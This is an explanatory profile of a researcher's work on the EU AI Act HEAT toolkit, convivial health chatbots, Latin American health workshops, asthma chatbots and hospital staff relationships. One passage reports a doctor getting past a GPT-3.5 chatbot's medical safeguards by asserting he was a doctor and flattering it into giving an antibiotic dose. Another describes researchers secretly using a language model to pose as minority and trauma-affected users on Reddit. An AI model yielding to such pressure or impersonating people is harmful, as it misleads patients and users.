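The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, makes some of this work compulsory. It sets the strictest rules, short of a ban, for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in employment, education and credit assessment. Their providers have to manage risks, document their data and monitor the systems after release. Peters has worked on the High-risk EU AI Act Toolkit (HEAT), a free web application to help them.

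Hollanek clearly leads the project and is the first author of both papers about it. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *In-depth EU AI Toolkit* page names Peters as one of four team members. She is the third of five authors on the paper about the toolkit's ethical basis and the fifth of six on the paper about its development. Neither paper lists individual contributions. Her influence is visible in at least one feature of the toolkit, which gives a reason for every task. The development paper cites her wellbeing guidelines as the source of that choice.

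In *The EU AI Act in Development Practice*, Hollanek, Pi and colleagues (2025) call their approach "pro-justice". They draw on feminist, anti-racist and disability scholarship to ask who gains power from a system and who is harmed by it. They think talk of "bias" is too narrow, since a system can be free of statistical bias and still harm people.

HEAT has seven "spaces" for different areas of work, such as data governance and stakeholder engagement. In the first space, a team defines the problem, explains what AI would add to existing solutions and reviews past failures of similar systems before defining the system's intended use. The toolkit includes examples of "exit doors", such as one company's decision not to build a recommendation engine for a gambling product. The 2020 framework did not include this decision about whether to build a system.

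*A Toolkit for Compliance, a Toolkit for Justice* (Hollanek, Vignali and colleagues, 2025) describes the toolkit's development and responds to criticism of toolkits, including that of Wong and colleagues. Academics often write toolkits that companies find too abstract, and companies tend to write checklists. The Cambridge researchers therefore worked with Ammagamma, an Italian AI company, and consulted an advisory board that grew from 12 to 23 members. They aimed the toolkit mainly at product managers, who can bring engineers, lawyers and business staff together. They also added tasks on business aims and working conditions.

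The team first planned a sequence of phases, much like the 2020 framework. Its advisers wanted developers to keep returning to ethical questions as a system and its surroundings changed, so the team replaced the phases with linked spaces. Work on data, for example, sends users back to their earlier assessment of harms. But a toolkit that felt impossible to finish could be daunting, and the industry partners pointed out that continual reflection is hard to fit around tight deadlines. As a compromise, the interface shows progress with colour instead of tick marks.

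These changes address the criticism that toolkits reduce ethics to a technical checklist. They do less about power inside a company, where the chief executive can still overrule a product manager who has documented good reasons not to use AI.

### Going beyond the law

HEAT also includes work that the Act leaves voluntary, such as assessing a system's environmental impact and involving outside stakeholders. Its options for participation range from consulting people to giving them lasting influence over a product's purpose, and it recommends paying them for their time. It also suggests companies appoint a Complaint Oversight Officer. Under the Act, people can complain to a public authority, but Hollanek and his co-authors want them to be able to seek redress from the provider as well.

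They justify these additions as faithful to the spirit of the law. This is debatable, because legislators considered several of these measures and chose not to require them. The additions are easier to defend on ethical grounds than as an interpretation of the law. The ethics paper is also wrong to describe accessibility as apparently voluntary, since Article 16 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to meet the accessibility rules in two existing EU directives.

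Others agree that compliance is not enough. *Fairness in AI systems development* (2025) applies John Rawls's theory of justice to the Act and finds that it gives limited support to basic liberties, equal opportunity and the least advantaged. By contrast, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act already demands too much of high-risk systems. A small company that shares her view is unlikely to welcome a toolkit with extra tasks, even though HEAT separates legal requirements from optional material.

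### Evidence of use

In August and September 2024 the team tried the toolkit with three executives from a small AI provider, 17 staff at a telecommunications company and 54 practitioners on a master's programme. Participants found it easy to navigate but wanted it to work inside their usual project management software. Several asked whether finishing every task would make them fully compliant, so the team added a page explaining what users can expect.

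These sessions tested whether people could use HEAT and led to improvements, but they weren't designed to show whether it makes AI systems safer or fairer. In June 2025, Hollanek and colleagues reported that the released version was "already in use", but they gave no figures and listed testing on real cases as future work. An outdated online entry from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence still describes the team as creating the toolkit.

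A global consultancy acquired Ammagamma during the project, and the industry authors now list Accenture as their employer. The toolkit's future depends partly on the firm's plan to keep the main version free and pay for updates by selling customised copies to clients.

Those updates will have to cover changes in the law. An amendment to the Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Companies have more time to use HEAT but less immediate reason to do so. They may also prefer to wait for the official technical standards, most of which are still in development, because a system that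 meets them is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding rules, a benefit that completing HEAT does not provide.

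## Judging chatbots by their effect on human relationships

In the METUX questionnaires, individuals report how a product affects them. In *Convivial Conversational Agents*, Calvo and Peters (2025) argue that designers of conversational agents, such as chatbots and voice assistants, should also study the effects on couples, families and communities. An agent that helps to care for a sick person is a bit like a new carer, who changes how everyone else involved gets on. The agent might contradict the family's advice, or a daughter might ring her father less often because it already checks on him every morning. The father could honestly report that he likes the agent even as the people around him become less involved in his care.

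They present this as a risk and describe no study that compared families before and after they began using an agent. *Relationship-Centered Care*, also a proposal, argues similarly that in mental health care, a patient's bond with an AI agent may give an "appearance of connection" and displace the people on whom long-term recovery depends.

### What they take from Illich

Ivan Illich was a social critic and former priest who attacked industrial society in *Tools for Conviviality* (1973). He argued that tools help people up to a limit, beyond which people end up serving the tools. He called a society "convivial" if it kept its tools within such limits, so that people could live together with autonomy and mutual dependence. The term comes from the Spanish *convivencia*, which means living together, as in a household.

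Calvo and Peters take three concerns from Illich: tolerant coexistence, autonomy and relatedness. The last two are also basic needs in self-determination theory (SDT), which offers tested questionnaires for measuring them, whereas Illich proposed no methods or measures. The two theories fit together fairly well, since SDT defines autonomy in a way that is compatible with depending on other people.

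Calvo and Peters quote Illich's phrase "responsibly limited tools", but none of their four recommendations limits how much care an agent should take over, and Illich would probably have wanted something stricter. They advise designers to study individuals and groups together, assess how automation affects relationships, involve stakeholders throughout, and ask how technology can extend people's reach instead of replacing them.

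### The example of dementia care

Nearly 1 million people in the UK live with dementia, and patients and their families generally want care at home for as long as possible. A form of support called a care ecosystem needs up to one case officer for every 40 patients. Covering the whole country would take about 25,000 officers, in addition to doctors, nurses and other health workers. Calvo and Peters say the health system couldn't afford this and might not find enough people anyway. The shortfall is even larger in poorer countries.

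Calvo and Peters base their moral case for automation on this shortage. Agents could carry out regular check-ups, respond first to urgent needs and help families use monitoring equipment. If many families would otherwise get no help, they think researchers have a "moral imperative" to study how agents could provide some help well. The argument depends on the shortage being as hard to fix as they say, and they don't compare the cost of 25,000 officers with the cost of building and supervising agents.

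They also worry that health services will measure the wrong thing. Community health organisations in the UK record over 100 million "care contacts" a year. If a service counts these "engagements", an agent will look very successful because it can hold far more conversations than a nurse. But a nurse who visits the same home for months may share meals and personal stories with the patient. This relationship is part of the care, but the count doesn't measure it, so patients could become lonelier even as the count rises.

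Calvo and Peters offer as a model a voice assistant that Seah and colleagues, including Calvo, reported in 2022. It runs on Amazon's Alexa and helps people with early-stage dementia practise mindfulness together with their carers. Patients, carers and experts in dementia and mindfulness helped design and evaluate it. The assistant is meant to improve the relationship between patient and carer, not to replace the carer. Calvo and Peters give no figures on whether the relationship improved, so the example is more useful as a guide to method than as evidence of benefit.

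### Objections

One objection is that the best way to protect human relationships is to keep AI out of them. Calvo and Peters agree that this will be right in some contexts. They cite community health workers in India, Brazil and Peru, who have less specialist training but have filled gaps in care and strengthened ties between neighbours. These examples answer the objection well, but they weaken the claim that Britain has too few people for the job, because Calvo and Peters don't consider whether similar roles could work there. They also don't say how a health service should decide against using an agent.

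They acknowledge that conviviality is also a value judgement. It assumes that tools should support coexistence, autonomy and interdependence, whatever values a community holds. They don't explain what to do when these aims conflict. In one of their examples, an agent discusses reproductive rights with an adolescent. They say the agent needs some sense of the family's values and of how any decision would affect other family members. But a teenager may have good reasons to keep the conversation from their parents, and an agent that gives weight to the family's wishes could fail the teenager who asked it for help.

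The third problem is measurement. Calvo and Peters know of no measure of conviviality in Illich's sense. SDT questionnaires can show whether each person feels autonomous and connected, but not how a family is doing as a group. Calvo and Peters suggest interviewing pairs or groups, observing them at home, and learning from other researchers' framework for assessing water technologies in communities. Until someone develops a version for health care, it will be hard to disprove a company's claim that its agent is convivial.

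### Families and health advice in Latin America

Some evidence suggests that families make health decisions together. *Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world* (Peters, Espinoza and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight workshops held in May and June 2024 with 108 Latin Americans in Peru, Argentina and Britain. Participants looked at line drawings of people talking and made up stories about those people's health conversations, which let participants draw on their own experience without revealing it. They then talked to a chatbot that played a character from their story. Peters translated the transcripts and led the analysis.

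A participant in Lima said that clinics often won't see older people who arrive without their adult children. Another, in the Andean city of Huancayo, said that many women move in with their husband's family, whose older members may see no need for them to give birth in a health centre. Peters and colleagues conclude that patient and family often act as one unit, so a chatbot that tries to persuade only the patient may achieve little.

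But workshop participants also described husbands and in-laws who stopped women from seeing a doctor. Health professionals said that patients hide things when relatives are in the room, and some expected them to be more honest with a computer. For these patients, a chatbot is useful because it is outside the family. The researchers want chatbots to offer this privacy and also let people share reliable information with relatives. Optional sharing allows both, although privacy is hard to guarantee in households where several people use the same phone.

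Participants in both countries feared that chatbots would displace formal care and that a company could exploit a chatbot's empathy to sell things. A doctor in Córdoba got past the medical safeguards by insisting that he was a doctor and then flattering the chatbot until it gave him an antibiotic dose. The chatbot used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that was already old in 2024, so this is poor evidence about current systems.

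The researchers organised their findings into a framework for "pluriversal" conversational AI. The term comes from work on designing for a world in which many worlds fit. The framework covers the individual, their relationships and the wider systems around them, such as transport, the economy and the supply of medicine. A chatbot might, for example, mistakenly recommend an electric air filter to someone with asthma who has regular power cuts and no glass in the windows. More data about a culture may not prevent such mistakes, because people within it live so differently. Peters and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could instead ask about people's circumstances and make fewer assumptions. They haven't tested this, and most of their participants came from a few places in two countries.

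### A chatbot for asthma

Peters also helped develop Brisa, a chatbot that people with asthma can use through WhatsApp or a website. In *A text-based conversational agent for asthma support* (2024), Cook, Peters and colleagues gave 150 adults access to Brisa for 28 days to assess whether it was usable and potentially effective.

For *AI-Enhanced Conversational Agents for Personalized Asthma Support in People With Asthma*, Moradbakhti, Peters and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,257 UK adults who said they had asthma. Though published later, the survey probably came before the Brisa trial, because the researchers describe testing a prototype as their next step. They found that 53% were interested in an asthma chatbot, but 85.5% would prefer to talk to a human about their asthma, including 81.7% of those interested in the chatbot. One of this group explained, "I need help now but cannot see my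 GP for seven weeks." For many people, then, a chatbot is a second choice for when human help isn't available.

People who wanted the chatbot were more likely to consider their asthma serious (about 43%, against 31% of the others) and less likely to feel very confident about managing it. This is encouraging because they may need more support. However, they were also more likely to trust the health system and to already get help from a GP. Moradbakhti and colleagues hoped that a chatbot could reach people who miss out on basic care, but these results suggest that it would appeal less to those people, although the differences are small.

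The researchers make seven recommendations, including using a familiar platform such as WhatsApp, making the chatbot reassuring and "like talking to a nurse", and seeking endorsement from a trusted body. Respondents judged a chatbot they had never used, and 95% were confident with technology, perhaps because the survey was online. The survey didn't examine how a chatbot would affect their relationships with nurses, doctors or family.

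### Relationships among hospital staff

Zhang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Workplace Relatedness Support among Healthcare Professionals*, studied relationships between staff at a London hospital. They interviewed 15 doctors, nurses and administrators, then held design workshops with 21 staff. They used the interviews to derive four layers of relatedness: informal interactions, close bonds within a team, care from the wider organisation, and a shared identity as health workers.

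Staff particularly valued short, unplanned conversations, and two interviewees said that formal support programmes attracted few people. This makes the first layer hard to design for. The workshops produced eight design concepts, including playful prompts for conversation in staff rooms, but prompting people to chat may spoil the spontaneity they value. A better example was an iPad that managers had installed on one ward to control the sound system. Staff started taking group selfies with it, and wanted it back after it was gone.

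Zhang and colleagues also cite a study in which nurses with high relatedness satisfaction tended to be more emotionally exhausted, perhaps because workplace relationships take time and effort. This finding counts against the METUX paper's claim that people can't have too much of a basic need. Still, the researchers sensibly advise keeping any activity brief and optional, and fitting it into existing routines.

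The researchers expect AI to save staff time, for example by drafting notes from conversations with patients. They want hospitals to protect that time and "reinvest" it in human connection. A hospital with long waiting lists will be tempted to schedule more patients instead, and the researchers don't explain what would stop it. They acknowledge that they studied volunteers at one hospital and tested no working prototypes. They also excluded relationships between staff and patients, which are central to the argument about dementia nursing.

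### Projects at the Ethical Design Lab

The Cambridge Ethical Design Lab currently lists three projects of its own, on digital wellbeing, the ethics of user interfaces, and AI in mental health care. It shares two more with Imperial, Community-led AI Health Futures and CALMS. CALMS develops culturally appropriate language models and addresses the same topics as the Latin American workshops. The dementia projects now appear on the page of Calvo's Wellbeing Technologies Lab at Imperial, which lists Peters as a collaborator. Positive Computing also lists Conversational Care, a "relationship-centred AI platform" for health communication. The platform appears to be an attempt to apply the argument about conviviality, but the listing includes no evaluation.

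The largest project is the Digital Wellbeing Observatory, a five-year study of how people across the UK use generative AI in their personal lives. Drage is the principal investigator and Peters and Hollanek are co-investigators, according to Positive Computing's *Digital Wellbeing Observatory*. The team plans repeated national surveys, community workshops and an annual "Digital Pulse" report with recommendations for schools, mental health services, designers and policymakers.

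Virgin Media O2, a broadband and mobile company, is funding the Observatory with a gift, according to the University of Cambridge's announcement, *Virgin Media O2 supports new Digital Wellbeing Observatory at Cambridge*. The company earns money by keeping people connected, so it has an interest in what the researchers conclude about digital life. The announcement doesn't specify whether the company will have any influence over the questions or the reports.

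Positive Computing's *Ethics at the Front-end* programme returns to Peters's original subject, the interface. It covers deceptive design, misleading charts, and features that may encourage compulsive use, such as infinite scroll and read receipts. *Ethics at the Front-End*, a published workshop paper, argues that AI ethics concentrates on algorithms and undervalues the design of what users see. It sets out a plan for mapping the issues but doesn't report how common or harmful they are.

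### Larger risks from AI

Peters has said very little in public about catastrophic risks from AI. Her clearest statement is a sentence in the 2025 paper with Calvo, where they mention "dystopian superintelligence narratives" but treat "very real and growing power disparities" as more important. They don't estimate how likely superintelligence is or argue that it would be safe. Peters doesn't appear to have discussed the subject further in talks or interviews, so there isn't enough evidence to call her either a believer in existential risk or a sceptic.

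In the paper's discussion of power in everyday technology, Calvo and Peters note that an agent's designers, training data and profit incentives shape the advice it gives in people's homes. They also describe an experiment on Change My View, a Reddit forum for debating opposing opinions. Researchers secretly used a language model to pose as members of minority groups, and in some cases as people who had experienced trauma. Reddit had earlier licensed its content to OpenAI, which used posts from the forum to train its models, including the one behind the fake accounts.
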